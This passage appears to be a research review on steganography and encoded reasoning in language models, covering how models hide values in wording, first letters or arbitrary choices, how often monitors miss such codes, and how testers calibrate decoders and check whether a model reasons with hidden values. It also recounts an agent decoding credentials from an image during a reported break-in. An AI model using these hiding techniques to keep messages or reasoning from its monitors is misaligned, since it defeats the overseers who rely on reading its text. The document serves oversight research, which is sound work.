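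An earlier experiment with text showed a similar pattern as long as the models shared a key. Researchers gave an encoder and a decoder the same list of numbers as a key, but let the encoder choose the method and did not tell the decoder what it was. OpenAI's o3-mini was particularly good at encoding, and DeepSeek and Gemini models decoded its messages as well as o3-mini itself did.

The results differed when the models had to supply the key themselves. The researchers asked each model to think of a bird species and encrypt a message with its Latin name. This is a fairly direct test of focal points, because the decoder had to think of the same bird without communicating. GPT-4.1 decoded about half of the messages it had encoded correctly, and other models did worse. Copies of a model may therefore share a preference that other models lack.

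This gives them little secrecy, as the inequality above shows. If the decoder settled on one bird each time and was right half the time, the encoder must have made its most common choice at least half the time. An auditor with access to GPT-4.1 could find that bird by asking the model a few dozen times for a bird. Even without access, an auditor who knew that the key was a bird could try all roughly 11,000 known species and keep whichever produced a readable message.

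The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on phrases that mentioned one bird species. The fine-tuned model became more likely to use that bird as its key, and no other model could decode its messages. The training had in effect given copies of the model a shared secret, which could be an obstacle for an outside evaluator who has only the text and does not know that the key is a bird. The developer could still ask the fine-tuned model to decode the messages.

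When the researchers asked o3-mini to hide a short message in harmless-looking text, using a list of numbers as the key, it often ignored the key, so a reader without the list was at no disadvantage. It also made simple calculation errors while encoding. The decoder often succeeded by trying different methods in its reasoning until one produced an intelligible message, which is consistent with the argument about recognising English. These models could not run code. Tools like those the image decoders had should make calculation errors much less of an obstacle, and a newer model may also use its key more reliably.

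In Anwar and colleagues' secret-recovery experiment, the enciphered traces of a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 helped ordinary GPT-4.1 much more than they helped GPT-5, although GPT-5 is the more capable model. But GPT-5's empty answers and the numbers that the cipher left readable could account for much of the difference. A fairer test would use secrets that contain no numbers. Until someone runs one, the bird names are better evidence that a model's relatives have an advantage.

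### When the partner knows more than the auditor

The inequality assumes that the encoder and its partner choose independently, which is false if they share private information. Suppose both have seen a customer number that the auditor has not, and both use it to select one of the three conventions with the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The partner now matches the encoder every time, while an auditor with one try is right half the time. But if the payload is a sentence, an auditor who tries all three conventions can still read it. Shared context protects such a message only if it selects from more conventions than the auditor can try, and it then acts as a secret key.

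Joint training can create an arbitrary convention like the one the lever players learned. Roger and Greenblatt's phrase table, for example, linked 18 bland sentences to 18 election years. There are 18!, or about 6.4 quadrillion, ways to pair them, and an untrained copy of the model could only guess which is right. An auditor with access to the trained model can recover the table by giving the model biographies with known election years and recording the opening sentence each time, until every year has come up. The same approach works for other fixed codes if the auditor can run the encoder on inputs with known payloads. It fails if the code depends on context that the auditor cannot reproduce.

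An auditor therefore needs the version of the model that learned the code. Copies of the encoder also share preferences through their weights, and another company's model may lack those preferences. Subliminal learning is an extreme case of this sharing.

Even a copy of the right model might decode a message for a partner but withhold it from an auditor. The auditor can pose as the partner, and the copy cannot treat the two differently if it receives exactly the same input from both. But the copy can tell them apart if a real partner would identify itself with something the auditor cannot imitate. That identifier is again a form of private context, used here to recognise the reader instead of to select the code.

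A partner may also know which text to look at, so it might need to decode only one trace. An auditor who checks a million traces against three conventions has to make three million attempts, and each could involve measurements and code, as the image decoders' attempts did. But a partner that relies on tools leaves a record. Clubic reports that the researchers behind the image experiment see no immediate danger, because anyone who monitors the model's tool calls can easily see the decoding, although the researchers found it hard to spot the encoded phrases in the images themselves.

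An agent that writes for its own later use has no coordination problem if it can remember what it did. Clubic, drawing on OpenAI's technical report, describes a case from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI agent converted a server's response into an image and decoded it to recover credentials for online storage. The agent already had the method and the image to decode, so it did not need a focal point.

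## How much help a decoder needs before it finds a payload

A decoder's false-negative rate is the share of payloads that it misses. Disputes about what a failed decoding means are often disputes about this rate, and a tester can measure it, at least for codes that the tester can think of. The rate depends heavily on how much help the decoder gets. In rough order of increasing help, a tester can:

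- hand over the text with no hint that it holds a message
- tell the decoder that there may be a message
- describe the convention
- add solved examples, meaning texts paired with their payloads
- allow more thinking time, which can go with any of the other kinds of help
- fine-tune the decoder on many labelled traces.

The evidence comes from separate experiments with different codes and models, so it does not give a single curve of decoding success against the amount of help. But it does show that one decoder can find no hidden message in a text that another decodes easily.

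### Noticing a message and reading it

Readers with no hint do badly at detecting codes that leave the wording unchanged. Schulz and colleagues used a program to encode random values in the spacing or capitalization of ordinary answers, then asked GPT-5-mini whether everything in each answer served the task. It rated 94% of the coded answers as unremarkable, the same share as untouched answers. Schulz and colleagues point out that a monitor with a description of the scheme could decode such text directly.

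In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Gemini 3.5 Flash hid four yes-or-no values in each of 400 answers by choosing between pairs of synonyms. Gemini rated these answers as less suspicious than ordinary ones, with averages of 0.47 and 2.47 on a scale from 0 to 10. But when it knew the rule and was asked to recover the values, it got all 400 answers right.

A warning that there may be a message does not always help. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) had models answer everyday questions, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while encoding a sequence of numbers in the first letters of their sentences. A program that had the table linking letters to digits then read the numbers back. When every number had one digit, Claude Opus 4.5 encoded 97% of them correctly, yet a Claude Sonnet 4.6 monitor flagged only about 1 in 100 of Opus's texts. The monitor flagged at most 12% of any group of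 texts from the three frontier models that Karpov compared.

The monitor missed the code even though it had instructions to look for hidden encoding, including signs such as patterns in the first letters of words or sentences. Karpov describes the monitor as having no hint about the method, but these instructions were a fairly specific hint, which makes the result more worrying.

However, the 1% comes from a monitor that only had to say whether a text hid anything, not recover the digits, so it isn't a decoder's success rate. The program could turn first letters into digits but couldn't judge whether a text was suspicious. Because Karpov shuffled the table between trials, a monitor that noticed the pattern would still have had to work out which letter stood for which digit. With the table, the same monitor might have read most of the numbers.

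A hint can be enough when the decoder can also run code, as with the messages hidden in pictures. Karpov's monitor only read the text and gave a verdict.

A hint could also raise the false-negative rate. GPT-5 returned empty answers when Anwar and colleagues gave it ciphered text, and if those were refusals, a more explicit request to decode might produce more of them.

### When the decoder knows the rule

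If a model tries to hide a message and another fails to recover it, either model may be at fault. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* separates hiding failures from recovery failures with a method called rolewise decomposition. The researchers collected 7,200 answers in which Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3.5 Flash had to hide a short phrase using one of six rules. A new instance of the same model received the rule and tried to recover the phrase. Separately, a program that knew the phrase searched the answer for it.

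The decoders recovered 4,821 phrases, or 67%. They missed the phrase in 168 of the 4,037 texts where the program found it, a false-negative rate of 4.2%. The rate was 7.0% for Claude, 3.6% for Gemini and 2.2% for GPT.

The encoder clearly caused many of the other failures. One rule required the model to start every other sentence with the next letter of the phrase, and 337 of GPT's 400 answers under that rule had too few sentences to spell the whole phrase. In a separate set of answers, GPT placed the letters wrongly in 382 texts. Its decoder mostly read these texts correctly, returning exactly the letters the rule actually yielded in 287 of them and the intended phrase in only 19.

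The program also misses some hidden phrases. Its first version found none in the 400 answers that Gemini wrote under a rule based on binary code, although Gemini recovered 331 of the phrases. The researchers then examined the texts and found that they could read the phrases from word lengths and first letters, neither of which the rule had specified. Adding six search procedures revealed phrases in another 706 texts across the whole collection. A check with 1,500 unrelated phrases produced no matches, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

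Even after that, the decoders recovered 946 phrases that the program could not find and that did not appear openly in the text. The program and the decoders probably both missed other phrases, so the 4.2% figure applies only to codes the program can read. When the program finds nothing, it may be searching for the wrong pattern, just as a model may be.

The decoders also varied widely around the low average. All three models received the same 158 texts, in which word lengths carried the message, and the same general rule. Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude 1, so their false-negative rates on these texts were under 1%, 88% and 99%. Gemini had written all but five of the texts, which may have helped it guess how the rule was applied. When the coded string appeared openly in the text, all three models did well, each recovering at least 86 of 87 messages in one common format and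 53 of 56 in another.

To find out where Claude and GPT were failing, the researchers took 72 of Gemini's texts and varied the help:

| What the decoder received | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The general rule | 5 of 72 | 16 of 72 |
| The rule, plus how and where to find the code | 57 of 72 | 30 of 72 |
| The code's symbols, already extracted | 56 of 72 | 72 of 72 |

The last row counts only exact matches, while the others ignore spaces and capitals. GPT's result in the middle row is a net figure, because the instructions helped it find 22 more messages but made it miss 8 that it had found without them.

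Most of the difficulty was in extracting the symbols. For the 12 texts that used word lengths, neither model could copy out the correct sequence, even with instructions. When given the correct sequence, GPT decoded all 12 messages and Claude decoded 11. A short program can count letters perfectly, so a decoder that can run code would probably miss far fewer messages. GPT also ran on a low reasoning setting, which may have made careful counting harder. But the researchers used the known message to work out where the code began and ended, and a tester looking for an unknown message could not give a decoder that help.

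Schulz and colleagues trained a model to design its own scheme, with a reward that depended on the share of values a fresh copy recovered using the scheme's description. Recovery reached 99% within 140 training steps for steganographic messaging and 98% within 100 steps for encoded reasoning. It stayed between 54% and 59% for steganographic reasoning, where guessing would give 50%.

The copy acting as decoder had the same kind of help each time, so the low score probably comes from the encoder. The encoder showed the same weakness when Schulz and colleagues supplied a scheme that a program could decode, recording the first of five values correctly but falling close to chance from the third onwards. However, the 99% figure overstates the decoder's ability, because training rewarded the encoder for writing text that this decoder could read. The decoder might do much worse on a code that developed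 without it.

### Examples, thinking time and training

Solved examples should help a decoder most when it does not know the convention, since each example rules out some possible conventions. There is little direct evidence for this. Schulz and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 up to five worked examples of encoded reasoning, and it tracked a ball under cups more accurately, even though it already had a description of the code. But the model had to both read and write the code, so the examples may have helped with either. However, examples did not enable a prompted model to detect subliminal traits reliably.

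Anwar and colleagues tested thinking time more directly, using traces of the coin puzzle in which "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails. The Sentinels were two Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Whenever a Sentinel was about to stop reasoning before it had used a fixed number of tokens, the researchers appended "Wait" to make it continue. The steganographic gap shrank as they raised the number of tokens.

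A Sentinel with more time could have solved the puzzle itself. Anwar and colleagues told it not to, and had GPT-5-mini check how often its reasoning explicitly worked out what the codewords meant. This happened more often with larger budgets, so at least part of the improvement came from decoding. They also told the Sentinel to decode any codewords in the trace, so the experiment shows what extra time does for a decoder that already knows to look for codewords. An unprompted reader might use the time for something else. Testers who allow more time should give the no-trace baseline the same budget.

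Two codewords with fixed meanings are about the easiest convention to work out, because the decoder can compare the trace with the puzzle it follows. If the puzzle starts with heads and the trace starts with "Sun", the obvious guess is that "Sun" means heads, and the decoder can check this against the later flips. Extra time should help less when the decoder has nothing to check a guess against.

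There is even less evidence about decoders trained on traces with labelled payloads. The closest cases are the models that Anwar and colleagues trained to write a code. Training made a large difference with the coin codewords but a small one with the cipher in the secret-recovery experiment.

That small difference is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, partly because the cipher left numbers readable. The fine-tuned model had also practised writing ciphered traces, not extracting secrets from them, and ordinary conversations made up 95% of its training data. A proper test would train the decoder on traces paired with their payloads, then test it on new traces in which nothing relevant is readable without the code. Even that training would not help the decoder read a keyed code without the key. Researchers can also try to decode hidden reasoning from a model's internal activity, a different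 method from giving the text to a fresh model.

### Measuring the false-negative rate

To calibrate a decoder, the tester plants known payloads in some texts and leaves others empty. The decoder then gets both sets of texts, with the same prompt, tools and thinking time as in the real test. Its detection rate is the share of planted payloads it finds, and its false-positive rate is the share of empty texts in which it reports a payload. Refusals and blank answers count as misses, though a different prompt might prevent them.

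Before running the decoder, the tester should check that each text contains its payload. Suppose a tester asks an encoder to hide a payload in each of 100 texts. The encoder succeeds in 60, and the decoder finds 54 of those payloads. The end-to-end recovery rate is 54%, but the decoder's detection rate is 54 out of 60, or 90%. The detection rate matters for interpreting a failed decoding because it shows how often the decoder misses a payload that is present.

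Removing plain statements of the payload matters more for some encoders than for others. In the main experiment of *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, they accounted for only 14 of the 4,821 recoveries. In a separate set of texts, however, 9.3% of Llama3.1-8B's messages were recovered, mostly from answers that contained the message outright.

Bayes' rule then turns the two rates into a conclusion. Take the earlier example again, with a 10% chance of a payload beforehand and a 5% false-positive rate. If the decoder finds 60% of planted payloads, it misses 40% of them, and the probability of a payload after a failed decoding is

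(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%.

If the decoder finds only 5% of planted payloads, the calculation becomes

(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 10%.

This decoder reports a payload in 5% of traces whether or not they contain one, so the failed decoding is not evidence about whether this trace has a payload.

Small calibration sets leave a lot of uncertainty about a decoder's detection rate. If a decoder finds none of 50 planted payloads, its true rate could still be about 6%, because the chance of 50 misses in a row at a true rate of r is (1 − r)^50, which does not fall to 5% until r reaches 5.8%. Such a decoder is useless for most purposes either way. The uncertainty matters more for a decoder that finds 30 of the 50. Its observed rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%, so the probability that a payload is present after the decoder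 fails to find one could be from about 3% to 6%.

A second decoder helps if it tends to miss different payloads. If two decoders each find 60% of payloads, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent, both will miss 16% of payloads. If neither finds anything in a text, the probability that it contains a payload falls from 10% to about 1.9%. But decoders often fail on the same texts. On the 158 texts that used word lengths, Claude found 1 message and GPT found 19, so adding Claude to GPT would have found at most one more. Measuring the joint detection rate on planted payloads is better than multiplying the separate rates.

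### Why planted payloads may be easier to find

Calibration measures how often a decoder detects planted payloads. It may detect real ones less often, most obviously because testers plant the codes that occur to them, and detection can depend heavily on the code. When Schulz and colleagues tested their monitor, GPT-5-mini, it flagged 96% of answers that started with the values as plain digits. It flagged 6% of answers that recorded the values in the spacing, the same rate as for answers with no code.

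With a prior of 10%, a tester who had calibrated on the digits would put the chance that an unflagged answer held a payload at about 0.5%, while one who had calibrated on the spacing would leave it at 10%. Schulz and colleagues used the conspicuous insertions only to check that the monitor could tell obvious cases from ordinary text, and they acknowledge that subtler cases surely exist.

Planted payloads are also often English phrases, which a decoder can recover from an imperfect reading. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* tested this by changing the hidden phrases. When a whole phrase was replaced, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was reading the text. When a single character was changed, it returned the edited phrase in only 4 of 58 cases and the original in 44. For example, it read "meeia molds us" as "media molds us". Correcting an unlikely spelling makes sense when the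 payload is a phrase, but a decoder can't correct a random number or a yes-or-no judgement this way. Detection rates measured on phrases may therefore overstate how often a decoder would recover the short values that matter in many reasoning traces.

In most calibration tests, the encoder also writes its message so that another model can decode it. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* told the encoder that another instance of itself should be able to decode the message, and named a rule that both would know. By contrast, a code that emerged in training would only have to work for the model that used it.

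Testers who plant a payload also know what to ask the decoder for. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to summarise loan applications in a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones, without mentioning nationality. In the data, nationality determined whether the applicant got the loan. From the summary, both the trained model and an untrained one could predict the loan decision 88% of the time. Yet the summary did not help either model identify the applicant's nationality, even after the researchers put much effort into the prompts. Both models could read the tone, but neither connected it with nationality. A tester who did not know the rule would have recorded a false negative, even though anyone who knew it could have told the nationality from the tone.

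Real payloads could sometimes be easier to find, because a model that has to compute in a hidden format may write stranger text than one that only hides a value it knows. Schulz and colleagues saw some sign of this in the task that involved many arbitrary choices. When they rewarded a large model only for its final answer and for avoiding suspicion, it learned to hide each step of its calculation, but the monitor gave its text an average suspicion score of 5.2 out of 10. A smaller model rewarded for every hidden step scored 1.2 by the end of training. The large model's score was still falling when training stopped, so more training might have removed the difference.

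Testers can make calibration more realistic by having one team design the codes and another set up the decoder without seeing the codes. The codes should include short payloads as well as phrases, and some should come from models trained to solve a problem rather than to send a message. If the detection rate is 90% for one kind of code and 5% for another, an average would be misleading, because a failed decoding is evidence against the first kind but leaves the probability of the second almost unchanged.

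## What a successful decoding shows about the model that wrote the text

A decoder can recover a payload more often than chance even if the encoder didn't use a code. The decoder may have solved the encoder's task itself, found the answer stated in plain words, or picked up a cue that any reader could use. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and there is a different check for each.

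| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder solved the task itself | Remove the trace, or swap in the trace from another question | The decoder still answers its own question correctly |
| The text states or implies the answer | Delete the passages that give it away | The decoder's score falls to the baseline |
| The text contains a correlated cue that anyone can read | Give the text to a similar model with no special knowledge | That model does just as well |
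| The encoder used a code | Edit the text so that the suspected rule gives a different value | The decoder's answer changes as the rule predicts |

Even if the text contains a message in a genuine code, the model that wrote it may not have used that message to reason. It could have worked out a value internally and then written it down in code.

### When the decoder solves the task itself

When the payload is a task answer, the no-trace baseline shows how often the decoder can work out the answer from the question alone. This baseline goes out of date as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their base model is better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. A tester who switches to a newer decoder has to measure the baseline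 again, or they will mistake answers the decoder can now work out alone for answers it decoded from the trace.

Removing the trace also removes many tokens, and some models can use extra tokens for internal computation regardless of their content. To avoid this problem, the tester can swap traces, giving the decoder one question with the trace from another question of the same type that has a different answer. Suppose the decoder was right 70% of the time with the proper traces. If it still answers the question it was given correctly 65% of the time after the swap, it was mostly solving the problems itself. If it gives the answer to the trace's original question 60% of the time, it was mostly relying on the text.

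A decoder may notice that the trace doesn't fit and ignore it, which would make the trace seem less useful than it was. The tester can also give the decoder the trace without the question, though many traces restate the problem in their first few lines.

Fine-tuned decoders need a further control, because a tester who tries 20 training settings and reports the best result may be reporting one that looks good by luck. To measure how well a decoder can score by luck alone, the tester shuffles the labels, so that each trace gets the payload value of some other trace, and repeats the whole procedure, including the search over settings. If there were no link between text and payload, the true labels would have a 1 in 100 chance of beating all of 99 shuffled repeats.

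A complete shuffle also breaks the link between the payload and simple features such as length, so scoring better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones does not prove that the decoder found a code. The tester can instead shuffle labels among traces of similar length, which preserves the link between payload and length. If the decoder scores as well on these labels as on the true ones, it probably learned nothing beyond length.

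### When the answer is in plain text

Searching for an exact copy of the payload misses many plain statements of it. If the payload is 84, a trace might contain "twelve sevens" or "two less than 86". A tester can look for such passages by cutting the trace off at successive points and checking where the decoder's score jumps. If the score jumps just after "now add 36 to 48", a hidden code isn't needed to explain the decoder's success.

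Deleting the passage and running the decoder again tests that explanation. But a lower score could also mean that the deletion removed part of a code in the same sentence. Rewording the passage without changing its content helps separate these two possibilities. A decoder that relies on plain meaning should still succeed, while one that relies on particular words should do worse. A code based on the choice of steps would survive the rewording, as it might in the distillation test.

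### A cue that any reader can use

The loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows how a text can carry useful information indirectly without hiding it from other models. Their model wrote positive summaries for Welsh applicants, who always got the loan, and negative ones for English applicants, who never did. A rule based on whether income exceeded expenses correctly predicted only 70% of the decisions, while the trained model predicted about 90% from its own summaries.

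The summaries look a lot like coded messages, since they never mention nationality but their tone lets the model use it. To test whether each model could interpret the tone, the researchers gave the trained model and an untrained copy each application with nationality removed. Each model predicted the loan decision with and without the summary.

The summary brought both models to 88% accuracy. That was a gain of 11 percentage points for the trained model and, as the published gap implies, about 22 for the untrained one:

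normalised gap = 1 − 22 ÷ 11 = −1.

The untrained model gained more because it started lower, at about 66% compared with 77%. It read the summaries as well as the model that wrote them did. Anwar and colleagues therefore call the encoding public and do not count it as steganography.

A public cue can still mislead an overseer. Neither model could recover nationality from the tone, so an overseer who predicted the decisions correctly might not notice that the system was discriminating.

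A public cue may also turn into a private one. Anwar and colleagues based their set-up on an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which the model also began by using tone as its cue. After much more training, that model switched to a code that helped it more than it helped an untrained auditor. Anwar and colleagues saw only the first stage, and they attribute this to differences in model capability and training stability. So a gap that is zero or negative at one point in training may be positive in a later version of the same model.

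### Evidence for a code

If the encoder's own model decodes a text much better than a similar model does, a cue that anyone can read is not enough to explain the difference. But Anwar and colleagues caution that the difference does not show intent, because the other model may just have been worse at using the text.

Working out the rule from one set of texts and testing it on another is more convincing. The tester edits each new text so that the rule gives a different value but the meaning and length change as little as possible. If the decoder's answers change to match the new values, it is reading the feature that the rule describes. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed this kind of test when researchers replaced whole hidden phrases and it nearly always returned the new ones.

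A successful decoding shows what the decoder can read in the text, but not why the model that wrote the text worded it that way. Training can give a model a habit of wording that happens to vary with the hidden information. To find out whether the model relied on the code, the tester has to experiment on that model.

### Recording a value or reasoning with it

Schulz and colleagues gave eight frontier models a description of a code and two worked examples, then asked them to track a changing state over ten steps while answering an unrelated question. In most of the experiments, the models could hide values but could not reason with hidden values. When the prompt supplied the values to hide, accuracy stayed near 100% at every position. When the models had to compute the values themselves, they typically got the first few right, and their accuracy on the rest was no better than chance.

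The models probably worked out the first few states internally and then wrote them down in code. To go further, they would have had to read each coded value back and use it for the next step. A decoding test that asked only for the first value would have succeeded without showing whether the models could reason in the code.

The researchers compared each model's final answer with the answer it gave without writing any reasoning. On the puzzle about a ball under five cups, steganographic reasoning did not help any of the eight models. GPT-5.5 did benefit from encoded reasoning, which did not require it to answer another question at the same time.

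What a successful decoding shows depends on the puzzle. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, can add up a list of numbers in parallel, so correct running totals in the text do not show that the model used them. The cup puzzle is much harder to do in parallel. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed size can follow the ball internally for only a limited number of steps. The theory does not give the limit for a particular model, so a model might still be able to follow ten steps internally.

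Fine-tuning on worked examples eventually taught several models to reason in the code. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, reached 95% accuracy at messaging after 500 training steps but needed 10,200 for steganographic reasoning. It first got a full sequence of nine values right at step 4,300, and it got fewer than 10% of sequences right until about step 9,500. Within roughly 900 more steps, it was getting more than 90% right. An overseer who tested the model at step 9,000 would have had little warning of what it could do at step 10,500.

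Schulz and colleagues suspect that the difficulty arises because the model has to decode the last value, update it, encode the result and continue the visible answer, all in a single pass through the network. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the one task on which models learned easily.

### A task full of arbitrary choices

That task is a packing problem. The model has to choose items of different weights and values to fit in a bag, and its instructions are to try a series of random selections and keep the best. Since the selections are supposed to be random, the model can record a hidden value by including or leaving out a particular item. Doing so doesn't hurt its performance on the visible task, so it can concentrate on the hidden one.

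Schulz and colleagues described the code to nine models, gave them eight worked examples, and asked them to track a state, either 0 or 1, through 24 changes. Only GPT-5.5 succeeded, recording the right value at all 24 positions and giving the correct final answer 92% of the time. When it had to answer without writing anything first, it was right 46% of the time, about the same as guessing.

This is the best evidence in the study that prompting alone can get a model to reason steganographically, but the improvement could also come from having more tokens in which to compute. GPT-5.5 scored 46% without the packing text, when it had far fewer tokens. A useful control would ask it to write the 24 selections with random choices before answering. If accuracy stayed near 50%, the hidden values would be the likely cause of the improvement.

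Models also learned the packing code quickly from rewards. With a reward for each correct hidden value, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from chance to 100% in about 20 training steps. With a reward only for the final answer and for looking innocent, it stayed near chance for all 40 steps, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30.

The prompt described the code in both cases, so the models did not have to invent one. Still, rewarding the larger model only for right answers was enough to make it use the code. Schulz and colleagues warn that real agents make many similarly arbitrary choices in their work, such as how to name variables in a program. Successfully decoding text with many such choices is more concerning than decoding ordinary prose, because the encoder is more likely to have been able to reason with what it hid.

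### Corrupting one value

A tester who knows the code can check whether the encoder reads its own hidden values. The tester changes one coded value in a trace to a wrong one, deletes everything after it, and lets the encoder continue. An encoder that relies on the trace should carry the error forward, while one that computes the values internally should return to the correct ones.

For example, a state that starts at 0 and follows the instructions change, keep, change, change should take the values 1, 1, 0, 1. If the tester alters the second value to 0, a model that reads its trace will write 1 and 0 next, because it applies the last two changes to the altered value, whereas a model that recomputes the state from the instructions will write 0 and 1.

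Schulz and colleagues ran this test on eight training runs in which a model had learned steganographic reasoning, with 180 continuations for each. In the two packing runs trained with rewards, 84% and 71% of the later values followed the error, wherever the researchers put it. In the fine-tuned Qwen model, which kept a running sum, an error in the first value affected only 2.5% of later values, one in the fourth affected 45%, and one in the fifth or any later position affected between 80 and 95%.

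The other five runs gave less tidy results. The chance column shows how often a random value would match either version.

| Model and hidden task | Later values that followed the error | Later values that returned to the truth | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small, running sum | 53% | 24% | 33% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, running sum | 28% | 43% | 33% |
| Inkling-Small, cups | 52% | 20% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120B, cups | 39% | 18% | 20% |
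| Nemotron-3-Super, cups | 32% | 31% | 20% |

On the cup puzzle, Inkling-Small and gpt-oss-120B returned to the correct state no more often than random values would have, so there is no sign that they recomputed the state overall. Nemotron-3-Super mostly recomputed the running sum, even though it had the same training as Inkling-Small. So one model can use a code to compute while another uses the same code on the same task mostly to record values, and successfully decoding the values from both would not reveal this difference.

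These percentages combine errors at all nine positions, which hides a trend. On the cup puzzle, the share of values that followed the error rose from about 20% when the error was in the first position to between 65% and 80% when it was in the last ones. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the models can recompute about three or four steps internally, and beyond that they mostly depend on what they have written. The models that failed to learn steganographic reasoning also stopped recording correct values at about that point, which supports this interpretation.

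The test makes the model continue from text it would not normally have written, which may confuse it, and some of the later values matched neither version. The test also shows only which source the model uses when the trace and the internal calculation disagree. A model that recomputes after an error might still normally read its trace, and one that follows the error might have managed without it. Schulz and colleagues call their evidence good but not conclusive. They did not run the test on GPT-5.5's packing answers, so the case for GPT-5.5 depends on the improvement from 46% to 92%.

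They also describe a version of the swap test for the encoder. The tester places the encoder's text under a different hidden question and asks only for the final answer. If the encoder rarely answers the new question correctly, its answer probably comes from the coded text. The tester doesn't need to alter the code, but this version shows less about which part of the text the encoder used.

### Better answers without a code

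An encoder can also do better on a task when told to hide its reasoning, even if it doesn't hide any. In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 solved a state-tracking task 75.6% of the time when told to hide its reasoning in first letters and 75.5% when told to use word counts, compared with 72.1% without encoding. They took the improvement as an early sign of encoded reasoning.

Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven models of similar ability, since GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Two of them improved when told to use the word-count code. But the instructions for the code also included a fuller explanation of the hidden task than the baseline prompt did. Adding that explanation to the baseline, with no request to encode anything, raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of the seven models. Compared with this fairer baseline, the code did not help any model.

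The first-letter code still seemed to help two models, by 3.7 points for GPT-5-nano and 5.3 for Qwen3-235B in a larger repeat. So the researchers decoded the first letters across the seven models and recovered between 10 and 40% of the hidden states, when guessing would have given 50%. The models were hardly using the code, and answers with more accurate letters were no more likely to be right.

Extra space to think does not explain the improvement, because on the longest sequences Qwen3-235B was right 58% of the time with the first-letter instruction and only 49% of the time when asked to write an ordinary answer before giving the final state. Schulz and colleagues think the instruction may have prompted the model to work through the task one step at a time without writing the steps in the code, but they have not tested this. Decoding was essential here because the improvement in accuracy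 alone looked like hidden reasoning.

### Hidden reasoning compared with filler

Karpov included several of these controls in the definition of success. Five Claude and GPT models had to answer an everyday question while solving a hidden problem. They also had to encode their reasoning in the first letters of their sentences. The hidden problems involved arithmetic, chains of additions, equations and mazes. Karpov adjusted the difficulty for each model and kept only problems that the model could solve with ordinary written reasoning but not by answering immediately.

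An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right and the monitor detected nothing. The model also had to fail the same problem both when it answered directly and when it wrote 400 full stops before answering. This last requirement excludes answers that the model could have reached from extra computation alone.

Across 18 combinations of model and task, the success rate never exceeded 11%, and in most it was zero. Some models ignored the instruction to hide their reasoning, some refused, and others wrote text that didn't decode to anything coherent. Whenever a model solved a meaningful share of the hidden problems, the monitor flagged its text. The code was probably not the only obstacle, since some models had encoded supplied numbers quite well in Karpov's counting task.

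The next table shows the number of problems on which exactly one of the two methods succeeded. Karpov repeated the two arithmetic tasks without the letter-to-digit table, in case memorising it had hurt the models' performance.

| Model | Main test: hidden reasoning only | Main test: filler only | Repeat: hidden reasoning only | Repeat: filler only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 | 1 | 5 |
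| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 | 2 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 | 5 | 5 |

Hidden reasoning never outperformed filler. The size of the difference is less certain, particularly for Opus 4.6, where filler did better on 128 problems in the main test but only 5 in the smaller repeat. The comparison also favours filler somewhat, because an answer given after filler (full stops) only had to be correct, while a hidden solution also had to evade the monitor.

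The results come from models that were given instructions but no training, and the reasoning tests used only first letters. Having to start each sentence with a particular letter makes it harder to write a sensible answer, whereas GPT-5.5 could choose freely in the packing task. Karpov's low success rates are therefore reassuring about ordinary prose, but they do not apply to text in which many choices are arbitrary.
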